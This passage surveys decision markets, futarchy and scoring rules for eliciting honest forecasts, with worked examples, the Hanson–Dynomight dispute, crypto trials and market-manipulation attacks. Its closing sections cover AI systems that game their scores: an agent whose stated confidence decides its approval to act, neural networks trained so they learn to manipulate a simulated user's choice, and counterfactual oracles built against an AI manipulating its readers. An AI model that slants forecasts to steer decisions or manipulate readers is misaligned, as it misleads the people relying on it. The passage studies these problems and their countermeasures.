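The theorem covers myopic, risk-neutral traders who have no stake in the decision, and each of these conditions matters.

Weighting the scores makes a decision market like a set of ordinary prediction markets, so a trader who plans several moves ahead can still bluff, as in those markets. But under certain conditions, the prices in ordinary markets end up reflecting everything the traders know, even if the traders are strategic, though this can take many rounds. Chen and colleagues argue that the same is true of decision markets if a trader's information about one action has no bearing on the others. They leave open what happens when information bears on more than one action, such as news about electricity prices that affects both solar and wind.

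Risk aversion is a bigger problem than usual because the payments are so uneven. Suppose a trader has $20, each point of score is worth a dollar, and every doubling of wealth matters equally to them. Honestly correcting the forecast for solar puts $13.33 at risk in the one case in twenty where the company builds it, and this trader would rather not trade. They would do better to lower the forecast only to 0.41, just above the one for wind. The company would then build solar 95% of the time, and the trader could lose at most about 50 cents. So a cautious trader again has a reason to steer the company towards the action whose forecast they have corrected. Securities don't solve the problem, since the same trader would also turn down a one-in-thirty chance of winning $26.

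A trader's outside stake in the decision is harder still to deal with. If the trader will earn $1 from a supply contract when the company builds solar, then lowering the forecast for wind to 0.32 raises solar's chance from 5% to 95%, which is worth 90 cents to them and costs only about 1.3 cents in expected score. The company could increase the market's payouts, but when two options have almost equal forecasts, a tiny lie is enough to swap their ranking. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes an AI agent with the same conflict of interest. The agent receives a score for its stated confidence on every task, so no outcome goes missing, but its confidence also determines whether it gets approval to act, and acting brings a separate reward.

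### Exceptions to full support

With only one expert, the decision rule doesn't always need full support. Under the Brier rule, a forecast of exactly 0.5 scores −0.25 whether the answer is yes or no, so the company can score it without seeing the outcome. The company could therefore promise never to take an action that the expert puts at exactly 0.5, give that forecast its score of −0.25, and weight the other scores as usual. Reporting honestly would still be the only way for the expert to maximize their expected score.

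This exception is not much use in practice, since a forecast of 0.501 would put the action back in the draw. Chen and colleagues prove that in every exception for a lone expert, any report that rules out an action has other reports arbitrarily close to it that rule out nothing. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, derive the formula for these single-expert scores from a broader theorem that also applies to auctions. The exception doesn't work in a market, because one trader might put wind at 0.6 and a later one might move it to 0.5. The company would then never build wind and could not score the 0.6 forecast.

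A more useful exception is when several people report at the same time. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) considers a lender who asks people in a community how likely their neighbours are to repay a loan. The lender averages the forecasts and lends to everyone whose average is above a threshold. The lender doesn't use a lottery, but the recommenders don't see each other's reports, so none of them knows which neighbours will get loans. As far as they can tell, any of their forecasts might be scored.

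The payments still need care. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two of three recommenders report 0.7 and 0.6 for a borrower. The loan goes ahead if the third reports anything above 0.2. York and colleagues use a score that is zero for a report of 0.2, whether or not the borrower repays. An honest recommender expects a positive score only if they believe the chance of repayment is above 0.2, so a recommender with a lower belief can't gain by talking the lender into the loan.

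Honesty is strictly best only if there is also some chance that the other reports are high enough to secure the loan even if this recommender reports zero. York and colleagues call this condition a "grain of no veto". It is harder to meet when the lender is cautious. With a threshold of 0.9 and equal weights, the lender needs more than ten recommenders to meet it.

Under this scheme, recommenders can gain by misreporting if the lender can afford only some of the loans, because borrowers then compete as actions do in a decision market. In York and colleagues' example, the lender can fund one loan, and the three recommenders' beliefs are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 for the first borrower and 0.4, 0.85 and 0.4 for the second. If all three report honestly, the first borrower gets the loan and the second recommender expects a score of 0.07. By reporting zero for the first borrower, the second recommender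 shifts the loan to the second borrower and expects 0.17.

York and colleagues fix this with a method from auction theory. In a simplified version, each recommender earns one point if the chosen borrower repays. If their report changes the lender's choice, they lose points equal to the resulting fall in the other recommenders' total forecast for whoever gets the loan. The second recommender expects 0.4 points from an honest report, which doesn't change the choice. Lying would raise the expected reward to 0.85, but it would also lower the others' total forecast from 1.3 to 0.8. After the 0.5-point deduction, the second recommender would expect only 0.35. Recommenders could still add the same amount to all their forecasts without affecting which borrower wins, but a minimum threshold for lending prevents this, provided no recommender has too much weight.

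Both schemes give strict incentives only if the reports stay secret. A recommender who learns that the other reports have already ruled out a borrower no longer has a reason to forecast honestly for that borrower.

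## The dispute over decision markets that do not randomize

Even if no trader lies to steer the choice, the prices in a decision market can mislead the people who use them. For example, traders might bet on a company's share price, with the bets called off unless the board fires the chief executive. If the traders bet honestly, the market price is the share price they expect in the cases where the firing happens. But the board needs to know the share price that firing the chief executive would *cause*. Statisticians write the first kind of quantity as P(A|B), the probability of A given that B happens, and the second as P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if someone steps in and makes B happen.

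The difference matters most for futarchy, Hanson's proposal to govern by such markets. Voters or shareholders choose a measure of success, traders bet on its value with and without a proposal, and the proposal passes if the price is higher with it than without it. Most versions use no lottery, so they can't use the weighted payments that decision markets with full support rely on.

### When the decision maker knows more than the traders

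Suppose a company is equally likely to have won or lost a big contract. Its shares will be worth 120 if it won and 80 if it lost, and a new chief executive would add 5 either way. The directors know whether the company won, but the traders don't. The traders do know that directors tend to fire people when business is bad. These directors will replace the chief executive 80% of the time if the company lost the contract and 20% of the time if it won.

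If the chief executive is replaced, there is an 80% chance that the company lost the contract, and the shares are worth 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 125 = 93 on average. If the chief executive stays, they are worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 120 = 112 on average. The price is therefore 19 higher if the chief executive stays, although a replacement would add 5 to the shares' value. No trader can profit by correcting these prices, because the shares will be worth 93 and 112 on average when the bets settle.

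Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* uses its title as the name for this gap between conditional and causal estimates. The gap is a form of the tilted belief, because what the directors know links the chance that a bet settles to how it would turn out. Hanson listed it as a potential problem in his 2002 slides for *Conditional Markets*. In 2015 the blogger Anders_H gave an example in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* where the choice between two presidential candidates has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack. The risk is 2/7 whichever candidate is put in office, but the risk *given* that a candidate wins differs between the two.

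### Dynomight's coins

If prices determined the decision, the directors' private knowledge would no longer affect the choice. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that this would not solve the problem, because traders also learn from each other.

Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads. A bet that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents. If a laser scan measures the coin first and the buyer gets a refund unless the coin favours heads, the bet is worth 60 cents, because the buyer's money is at risk only if the coin is the better one. In a market, the information comes from other traders instead of a scan. If the organizer flips the coin only when the price ends above 50 cents, the flip is more likely to happen when other traders have found evidence that the coin favours heads. So a trader who thinks the chance of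 heads is 40% should bid a little more than 40 cents. Dynomight expects the difference in this case to be under ten cents.

A commenter objected that this reasoning applies only to bids that don't change the decision. Suppose a market on cancer treatments includes amputating the left leg, which is the best option only if certain test results, with a 1% chance, come back. Traders can safely bid up amputation while it looks unlikely to be chosen, because they will get refunds unless the tests support it. But a trader whose own bid causes amputation to be chosen won't get a refund. The prices of unlikely options might therefore be too high without changing which option is chosen.

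Dynomight gives an example in which prices also rank the options wrongly. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organizer will flip the coin with the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. Although A is slightly more likely to land heads, traders will pay more for B if they expect someone to discover which kind of coin it is. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, and traders will get their money back because the bets on B will be cancelled.

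Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up this market and promised to reveal B's type 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed B to 90%. Another user created derivative markets to try to correct the price, but the gap remained.

Dynomight took this as confirmation. But the high price did not necessarily harm the decision. Everyone knew B's type by the time the market closed, so the organizer would flip B if it always landed heads and A if it didn't. Before the reveal, that plan had a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 83.6% chance of heads, far better than either coin alone. The 90% price would have misled only someone who acted on it before the reveal.

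Dynomight therefore proposed a harder version. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market at once, a 2 reveals B's type, and any other number changes nothing. The close and the reveal are equally likely to come first. If the close comes first, a bet on B has a 59% chance of winning. If the reveal comes first, the bet wins when B always lands heads and the buyer gets a refund when it doesn't. The break-even price x solves

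0.5 × (0.59 − x) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − x) = 0,

which gives about 74 cents. Since A is worth only 60 cents, the organizer flips B whenever the market closes before the reveal, and that is the wrong choice. It costs only one percentage point here. But by the same calculation, B is worth more than 60 cents as long as its chance of always landing heads is above 43%, so the organizer could end up flipping a coin with a 45% chance of heads instead of one with 60%.

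The *Manifold* newsletter compares the example to gerrymandering, which is a real danger but takes deliberate effort to create. It objects that traders rarely know such exact odds, that a reveal just before the close is contrived, and that a real government might average several markets or leave the final decision to a council. The first two objections seem too strong. The bias requires only that traders expect useful news, not that they know exact odds, and news can be timed in this way because companies publish results on fixed dates. Leaving the decision to a council with its own information could bring back the problem of the directors.

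Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't help as long as the organizer cancels every bet on an option whose price ends too low. Suppose two traders agree about when a coin will be flipped and how it will land if it is, but one thinks the coin has a 20% chance of heads in the cases where the flip is cancelled and the other thinks 50%. Every bet is worth the same to both traders, even though they disagree about the coin.

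This proof does not apply to a lottery with weighted payments, because each coin always has some chance of being flipped. If Bailey had given the lower-priced coin a 5% chance of being flipped and used Wang and Pfeiffer's weighted securities, a bet on A would have been worth 60 cents and a bet on B 59 cents, whatever traders expected to learn.

### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both coin markets have badly biased prices. He replies that the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then appears, and that information then influences the decision. Both coin markets deliberately introduce new information between the pricing and the decision, and Hanson advises anyone running a real market not to do this.

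Organizers can avoid this problem by letting people with inside knowledge trade, or by having the decision makers tell traders what they know. If the directors announce whether the company won the contract, the prices become 125 and 120 if it won, or 85 and 80 if it lost, and in both cases the price is higher with a new chief executive. Organizers can also announce the exact time of the decision and measure prices over a short period just before it. Hanson would pay extra for information shortly before that period, so that traders reveal news that might otherwise come out during it.

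Sometimes nobody knows when the decision will come, as in Dynomight's harder version. Hanson would then hold a market just before each possible decision time, with the options "coin A", "coin B" and "wait". A bet on flipping B now is worth 59 cents, because nothing can be learned between the trade and the flip. The price of the "wait" option includes the benefit of finding out B's type.

Hanson also thinks the bias seldom reverses the advice. In his illustration, traders know only that the share prices with and without the chief executive lie within an oval on a graph, while the decision maker knows the exact point. He chose the oval to produce the wrong advice, and reports that most ovals with other correlations don't. The illustration doesn't show how often real decisions resemble the cases where the advice is wrong.

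As a further safeguard, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. This is less harmful than adopting bad proposals at random, and it shows what happens when a proposal is rejected by chance rather than for a reason. In the share example, a lottery would cancel one in twenty planned replacements. The cancelled replacements, like those that go ahead, mostly follow a lost contract, so the shares are worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 120 = 88 on average after a cancellation. They are worth 93 on average when the replacement goes ahead, which gives the correct effect of 5.

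A commenter asked whether the bets would have to depend on the lottery itself. In this example they would, because the lottery accounts for fewer than 5% of the cases in which the chief executive stays, so it barely changes the price of ordinary bets conditional on the chief executive staying.

| Arrangement | Price if replaced | Price if kept | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors decide on private information | 93 | 112 | −19 |
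| Directors announce that the company won the contract | 125 | 120 | +5 |
| Directors announce that the company lost it | 85 | 80 | +5 |
| 5% lottery, ordinary bets | 93 | 111 | −18 |
| 5% lottery, separate bets on cancelled replacements | 93 | 88 | +5 |

Hanson says selection can still distort the estimates for adopting a proposal. The price of 93 remains well below the 105 that a replacement would produce on average. The lottery also provides no evidence about replacements that the directors never planned. If a new chief executive would add 20 after a won contract and nothing after a lost one, the average benefit would be 10. The separate bets would show only 4, because most planned replacements follow a lost contract. Those bets would also settle just 2.5% of the time, so traders would have little reason to tie up money in them.

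### Policies that signal good times

Some critics go further than Dynomight and call futarchy parasitic. They argue that traders' expectations about what a decision would indicate can cause the bias, even without a scheduled reveal or secretive directors.

Suppose a company is considering a new headquarters that would lower the value of its shares by 2. The shares will otherwise be worth 120 in a good year and 80 in a bad one, with equal chances, and traders each have some evidence about which it will be. They expect the proposal to pass 70% of the time in a good year and 30% of the time in a bad one, because a confident company is more likely to build. The share price if the headquarters is approved is then 0.7 × 118 + 0.3 × 78 = 106, and the price if it is rejected is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 80 = 92. The price is higher with the headquarters, even though it wastes money, because approval suggests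 a good year. Traders could similarly cause a useful rescue plan to be rejected because its approval would suggest that a crisis was coming. The critics call this parasitic because traders profit from their knowledge of the business while the shareholders pay for the headquarters.

However, the prices would not stay at 106 with the headquarters and 92 without it. At those prices the proposal would always pass, so approval would reveal nothing about the year, and the price with the headquarters would fall to 98. The price without it could stay at 92, since the organizer would always cancel those bets and nobody would lose money on them. But a trader could tip the decision, as described earlier, by buying enough of those bets to push their price just above 98. The company would then reject the proposal. Because the trader caused the rejection, it wouldn't be a sign of a bad year, so the shares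 would be worth 100 on average and the trader would make a profit.

The trader can't be sure of the profit, because the people selling those bets may have seen bad sales figures. Traders would be more confident about breaking the pattern if they all had the same information. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when information is spread among many people, which is also when a market should be most useful.

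The critics also say that randomization wouldn't fix futarchy. If a coin toss settled 5% of decisions, the chances of approval in good and bad years would move only from 70% and 30% to 69% and 31%, and the price gap would shrink from 14 to about 13. Another proposal, to let bets settle only in a small random share of cases and follow the prices in the rest, would make manipulation cheap. A contractor who overpays by $1 million to make its bid look good loses only $10,000 on average if 1% of the bets settle. Honest traders who bet against the contractor would also rarely get paid.

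These objections are sound for unweighted bets. But if every option has some chance of being chosen, weighted payments restore both the contractor's expected loss and the honest traders' expected gain. The critics therefore go too far in claiming that no payment scheme can produce causal prices that an organization can act on. Their objections about the expense and about traders who have a stake are stronger.

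Much of the remaining dispute is about how large the bias is. Hanson and Dynomight agree that cancelled bets give biased prices when relevant news can arrive between the trade and the decision, and that randomization can remove the bias. Neither has shown how much such news usually arrives, or how often it changes which option has the higher price. Hanson hoped to run laboratory experiments to find robust ways of using the prices to choose an option.

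They also have not settled a disagreement about theory. In the comments under the post, Dynomight pressed Hanson to state the assumptions under which prices would converge to causal effects. Hanson answered that they converge to whichever conditional estimate is "most profitable", and that decision makers should use the same one. That doesn't answer the question, because the most profitable estimate for a bet on coin B was 90 cents or more. Whether expectations alone can keep a wasteful headquarters in favour is also a theoretical question, and depends on what traders can infer from each other's trades.

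### Futarchy in use

Most working examples come from cryptocurrency. DAOs are online organizations whose members usually vote with tokens, and some have begun to replace votes with markets on the token's price. In MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, people trade one version of the token that counts only if a proposal passes and another that counts only if it fails. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a rule that passes a proposal if the average "pass" price over the trading period is at least 3% above the average "fail" price. An average is harder to manipulate than a single closing price, but it includes trades made before late news arrives.

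By early 2025 MetaDAO had run 62 of these markets for nine organizations, according to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025). Since May 2024 they had attracted $2.26 million of trading, in 10,318 trades averaging about $219. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* puts the platform's fee revenue for the last quarter of 2025 at $2.51 million. These figures show that people will use futarchy, but not whether it leads to good decisions, because nobody sees what the token would have been worth after the opposite decision.

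MetaDAO may also be an unusually easy case. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence* (2024) judges MetaDAO's markets well suited to maximizing a token's value but finds it debatable whether they would suit every kind of governance. A token's price depends heavily on confidence, so a policy that signals strength might itself raise the price.

Optimism, which supports a group of linked blockchains, ran a more informative trial in 2025. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that a futarchy market and the usual grants council each picked five of the same 22 projects for a grant. The grants were meant to increase, over 84 days, the value of the assets that users deposited in the projects. After removing 4,122 suspected bots, the organizers had 430 forecasters, who made 5,898 trades with play money.

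The market and the council picked two of the same projects. Deposits in the market's picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's, mostly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market also picked the worst performer of all the selected projects. Each method made only three picks that the other did not, so the result is weak evidence about which is better. A commenter on *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* wrote that the council had to rank projects without knowing how they planned to use the money, although Optimism says the council was free to run its normal application process.

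The forecasts were far too high. Traders predicted total growth of about $239 million for the five market picks, but actual growth was about $31 million. They had ranked Rocket Pool first with a forecast of $59 million, and its measured deposits stayed at zero. Selection bias could push forecasts up, but Optimism suggests simpler causes. These include the use of play money, which meant traders risked no real money on wild forecasts, and traders' desire for their favourites to win grants.

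Even accurate prices wouldn't have shown Optimism where its grants would do the most good. The market priced how much each project would grow if it received a grant, so a project that was going to grow anyway would have a high price even if the grant helped very little. Hanson's original design avoids this by pricing each outcome both with and without the proposal.

Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* estimated the grants' effect by comparing projects just above and below the cutoff. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth got a grant from the market. At first the grants appeared to increase deposits. Once the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth, the estimate was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Five funded projects are too few to rule out a real benefit.

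Traders on Manifold also used a decision market to play rock, paper, scissors against a user called Tumbles, and won 4–3. The *Manifold* newsletter doesn't treat this as a serious test, and random play would have won the series half the time.

### Proposals designed to exploit the prices

None of these trials tested futarchy against proposers who set out to exploit the bias. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, works through five ways they might do so, using hypothetical numbers. It assumes that a proposal passes if its "pass" price is at least 2% above its "fail" price.

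One attack exploits decision selection bias. A proposer asks for $600,000 for a marketing campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will take part. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the exchange and $100,000 without it, and the exchange has a 20% chance of joining. On average the organization would lose $280,000. But if the news may come out during trading, the proposal is more likely to pass when the exchange joins, so the "pass" token is worth more than the campaign's average value would justify. Proposers therefore have a reason to leave important details unsettled until trading has begun.

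Hanson's remedy of letting informed people trade may not be enough here. The post points out that a trader who knows the campaign is overpriced could still prefer to buy "pass" tokens early, which adds to the bias, and plan to sell them at a profit if their price rises towards the threshold.

A different attack works even when the prices are causally correct. A company that supplies trading funds asks for a $500,000 renewal worth only $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its funds if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the "fail" price from $1.00 to $0.965, so the proposal needs a "pass" price of only about $0.984. The "pass" price is $0.99, so the proposal succeeds. Once the company has made the threat, paying is better than refusing, but the company might never have threatened an organization known to refuse.

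A proposer can also buy "pass" tokens. A proposer who wants a worthless $1 million contract might have to overpay by 4 cents on each of 10 million tokens, which would cost $400,000 and still leave a profit. The proposer bears this cost only if the proposal passes.

One reader replied that token holders would defend themselves. An extractive proposal might take 1–2% of an organization's value, but this reader would sell at a 5–10% discount if it passed, because its approval would suggest that similar proposals could pass. Decision selection bias protects the organization here, since the discount comes largely from what approval reveals. The post's author agreed that this could help, but replied that many holders would rather keep their tokens than sell at the market price, and that randomizing to remove the bias elsewhere would also weaken this protection. The author's own solution is to have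 trusted reviewers screen proposals, though the reviewers could then approve their own bad proposals and block other people's good ones.

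## Ways to get honest advice without randomizing over actions

A company that won't randomize its choice can't give an expert a strict incentive to be honest about every option. But it may not need honest forecasts for the options it rejects. If it gives those up, it can always take the best action and still learn how likely that action is to succeed.

### Asking only for the best action

In an earlier example, an expert thought that one action had a 50% chance of success and another had 25%. Under the Brier rule, the expert did best to steer the company towards the worse action, because its result was easier to forecast. Othman and Sandholm devised a score that removes this motive. If the company takes an action to which the expert gave a probability p of success, the expert earns

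1 − (1 − p)² if it succeeds, and −p² if it fails.

This is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success. An honest expert expects

p · [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − p) · (−p²) = p².

Misreporting lowers the expected score by the square of the gap between belief and report. The expert can therefore expect at most 0.25 if the company takes the better action and 0.0625 if it takes the worse one. Since p² rises with p, the expert always does best by getting the company to choose the most promising action and honestly reporting its chance of success.

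Under the Brier rule, 1 is the smallest bonus that works for every pair of actions. With a bonus of 0.5, for example, an honest expert would expect a total of p² − 0.5p. That is −0.0225 for an action with a 5% chance of success and −0.0625 for one with a 25% chance, so the expert would again recommend the worse action.

Othman and Sandholm call a rule like this *quasi-strictly proper*. The expert has a strict incentive to identify the best action and forecast it honestly, but not to be accurate about the rest. An expert could forecast zero for every rejected action, or a value just below the favourite's. The company therefore doesn't learn how much better the favourite is than the runner-up, which it might want to know if the favourite becomes more expensive.

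The method also works only when there is a single expert. In a market, each trader's payment is the difference between two scores, so the bonus cancels out and leaves the plain Brier rule.

Chen and colleagues extend the idea to decisions with more than two possible outcomes. The expert recommends one action and forecasts the probability of each outcome. Suppose a convex function G assigns higher values to forecasts the company prefers. Under the proper scoring rule built from G, an expert who honestly reports a forecast p has an expected score of G(p). The expert therefore does best by recommending the action with the highest G(p), which is the action the company prefers. Chen and colleagues call this a *recommendation rule*.

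They also prove that a recommendation rule exists only if some convex function matches the company's preferences. The expected payment for any fixed report is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes. For each action, the expert picks the report with the highest expected payment, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. So the expert ranks actions by a convex function, whatever payment rule the company uses.

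This excludes anyone who would rather toss a coin than choose, such as a charity with one scholarship and two equally deserving students, because a convex function never ranks a mixture above the best of the options in it. But a company that wants the highest average profit can use expected profit as G. The payment is then a fixed percentage of the profit. The expert has a reason to recommend the most profitable action, but no reason to forecast carefully, since the percentage is the same whatever the forecast.

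### Selling shares to the expert

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that if a company's score never rewards a bad recommendation, it can strictly elicit only the expected utility of the recommended action, meaning the average value of its outcomes to the company. This limits how far the company can reward a detailed forecast along with a good recommendation.

They show that an ordinary quadratic score can reward an expert for recommending a bad action. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The best action makes all ten equally likely, and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. An honest forecast for the best action has an expected score of 0.1, but an honest forecast for the bad action scores 1, so the expert recommends the bad action.

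Choosing a different scoring rule doesn't help. Suppose a project can return 0, 50 or 100. Under a steady plan the chances are 10%, 80% and 10%, and under a risky plan they are 40%, 20% and 40%. Both plans return 50 on average, so a company that cares only about the average is indifferent between them. If the expert expected to earn more from recommending one plan, they would still recommend it after a tiny improvement made the other plan better. To get honest advice, the company must therefore make the expert's expected payment the same for both plans.

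The same must be true of every forecast with an average of 50. The expected payment for a given report is linear in the true probabilities, and it can't exceed what an honest report would earn. A linear function that never exceeds a constant but reaches it in the middle of its range must equal the constant everywhere. So an expert who describes the steady plan as risky expects to earn as much as one who describes it correctly. With only two outcomes, no information is lost, because the average determines the probability of success.

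Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that every proper rule of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, at prices that rise with the number bought. Othman and Sandholm's rule, for example, is equivalent to selling shares that each pay 1 if the action succeeds, at a price that starts at zero and rises by 0.5 for every share bought. An expert who believes the probability of success is p keeps buying until the price reaches p. They end up with 2p shares at a total cost of p², for a net payoff of 2p − p² = 1 − (1 − p)² after a success and −p² after a failure. The number of shares they buy reveals their belief, and owning the shares gives them a reason to recommend the best action.

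The company pays for the quality of its options as well as for information. If everybody already knows that an action has a 90% chance of success, an expert who merely repeats this still expects to be paid 0.81. The company must also put a value on every outcome. That is easy when it cares only about profit, but much harder for a government choosing a health policy.

If any of several experts might have information that changes the decision, none of them can be allowed to profit from the project's failure. The randomized solar market could safely let a trader bet that solar would lose money. Without the lottery, that bet would give the trader a reason to recommend a bad project.

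The company also cannot pay experts according to how much they change its mind, as a prediction market does. If two pieces of evidence lead an expert to expect the same final value, the expected payment must be the same for both, even if one overturns the decision and the other changes nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest offering more to experts whose information is likely to be useful, with the amount set before anyone knows what that information is.

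There is an exception when an adviser can no longer affect the decision. Suppose one adviser sometimes learns for certain which action is best, and a second knows the probable outcomes of every action. If the first names the best action, the company will take it whatever the second says. The company can then pay the second an ordinary Brier score for a full forecast of that action's outcomes.

### Experts who care which action the company takes

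Shares give the expert a stake in the company's success, but many experts already have a stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes that the decision maker subtract the value of this existing stake from the payment. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. Her weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has an interest in her renting it.

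Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is at least 40%, and the forecaster gains 10 cents when she does. A forecaster who believes 30% loses only 1 cent in expected Brier score by reporting 40%. The mayor can prevent this by subtracting 10 cents from the Brier payment whenever she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the forecaster's private gain, so an honest report is best. Boutilier proves that every proper payment scheme is a proper score minus the forecaster's own benefit from the decision.

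A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% may refuse to take part, because they would expect to pay the mayor 35 cents. The mayor can fix this by adding 35 cents to every payment. In this example, the extra 35 cents also ensures that a forecaster who thinks she would rent the hall anyway wouldn't do better by staying silent. She doesn't have to reveal her 40% threshold in advance, as long as the forecaster trusts her to deduct the right amount for whatever she decides.

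The mayor does have to know how large the forecaster's stake is. If she knows each of the forecaster's possible benefits only to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if she always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. Under the Brier rule with midpoints, if the range were 1 cent wide, misreporting by more than ten percentage points would be unprofitable. Smaller lies affect the mayor only if they move the forecast across her threshold, and near the threshold she is nearly indifferent between the venues.

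In Boutilier's model, everyone finds out whether it rained, wherever the mayor held the ceremony, so the deduction doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes. But it can be combined with methods that do. In the weighted solar market, for example, the company could subtract $1 from a trader with a $1 supply contract that depends on solar. The trader could avoid the deduction by hiding the contract or trading under another name.

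### Setting experts against each other

Paying for results requires the company to say how good each outcome is. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids this requirement by making experts compete. Each expert receives a proper score for their forecast of the chosen action, minus the average score of the other experts. With two experts, one's gain is the other's loss. The company takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any expert.

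The table uses Brier scores to apply this to the actions with a 50% and a 25% chance of success. Each pair of reports lists the better action first.

| First expert reports | Second expert reports | Company takes | First expert's expected payment | Second expert's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 | Better action | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 | Better action | −0.16 | +0.16 |
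| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.25 | Worse action | −0.1225 | +0.1225 |
| 0.10, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.25 | Worse action | 0 | 0 |

An expert can no longer gain by choosing an action that is easy to forecast, because the rival's score improves just as much. An expert who understates the better action's prospects or overstates the worse action's loses to an honest rival, though only overstating changes the decision. If both experts understate the better action's prospects, as in the last row, either could earn 0.16 by telling the truth about it.

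Hudson proves that this scheme is quasi-strictly proper with two or more experts. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no expert can expect to gain by changing only their own, the company takes the best action and all the experts forecast its outcome honestly. Hudson also proves that among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Honest experts expect to earn nothing from such scores, so the company would have to pay them a flat fee.

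The theorem makes the strong assumption that all the experts know the true probabilities. Without it, experts can again have an incentive to steer the decision, as in an ordinary decision market. Suppose the company averages two forecasts for each energy source instead of taking the higher one. Both experts give wind a 40% chance of profit. For solar, one says 2/3, and the other is convinced the true figure is 10%. If the second expert reports 10%, solar's average is about 38%, the company builds wind, and neither expert earns anything. If the second expert reports 14%, the average rises just above 40%, the company builds solar, and the second expert expects to beat the first by about 0.32.

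Taking the higher forecast could let one overconfident expert decide the matter. The company would build solar because of the 2/3 forecast even if both experts were honest. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts instead works for two experts who share the same knowledge, provided the company's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more experts, a lone honest expert may be unable to get the company to choose an action whose prospects all the others understate. The company can fix this by occasionally leaving a randomly chosen expert out of the average.

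A company that also wants honest forecasts for rejected actions could choose an action on which the experts disagree whenever there is one. If the experts were perfectly informed, every forecast would then be honest and the company would still choose the best action. In practice, even a tiny error would create a disagreement and could lead the company to choose a terrible action. Hudson's more useful result is that the company can get strictly honest forecasts for all the actions it would be willing to take by randomizing over only those actions, whereas full support would also require some chance of choosing the bridge that might collapse.

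Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight background variables. A simulated user chose among the actions according to the forecasts, and the training deliberately let the networks improve their scores by influencing that choice. Networks trained on an ordinary score became the most accurate about the actions the user took. But after some early progress, their accuracy over all eight actions fell sharply and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

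In one version of the zero-sum training, each network competed against an identical copy of itself. In another, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two different forecasts, a rough stand-in for experts who disagree. The second version was also the best at retraining networks that had already learned to manipulate, and it reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. These results suggest that the method tolerates some disagreement, but two noisy versions of one network have almost all the same information, unlike two people with different private information. Hudson lists private information as a problem still to solve.

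### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A forecast can also change an outcome directly. If a respected adviser predicts that a company's profits will rise, investors may help make the prediction true. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show that a forecaster can avoid this circularity by making the forecast conditional on the factors through which it affects the outcome. But they prove that ordinary proper scores can still fail to elicit the correct conditional forecast.

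Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, take a different approach. They consider an AI system that only answers questions, which they call an oracle, and worry that a very capable one could manipulate people through its answers. Their *counterfactual oracle* receives a reward only when nobody sees the answer. Before anyone reads it, a random draw decides whether to hide it. The reward is

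R = I · S(answer, outcome),

where I is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper score. When the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and calculates the score. When it isn't, the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

This is resolution by lot, except that the same draw also determines whether anyone reads the forecast. The oracle can't earn anything by influencing readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the forecast. Its best answer is the expected outcome *given that nobody reads the answer*.

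That answer can be wrong when people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 when the forecast stayed hidden. When investors saw the forecast, a company earned 70% of that hidden-forecast profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and the company earned 7.8 when investors saw the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts, but not for published ones.

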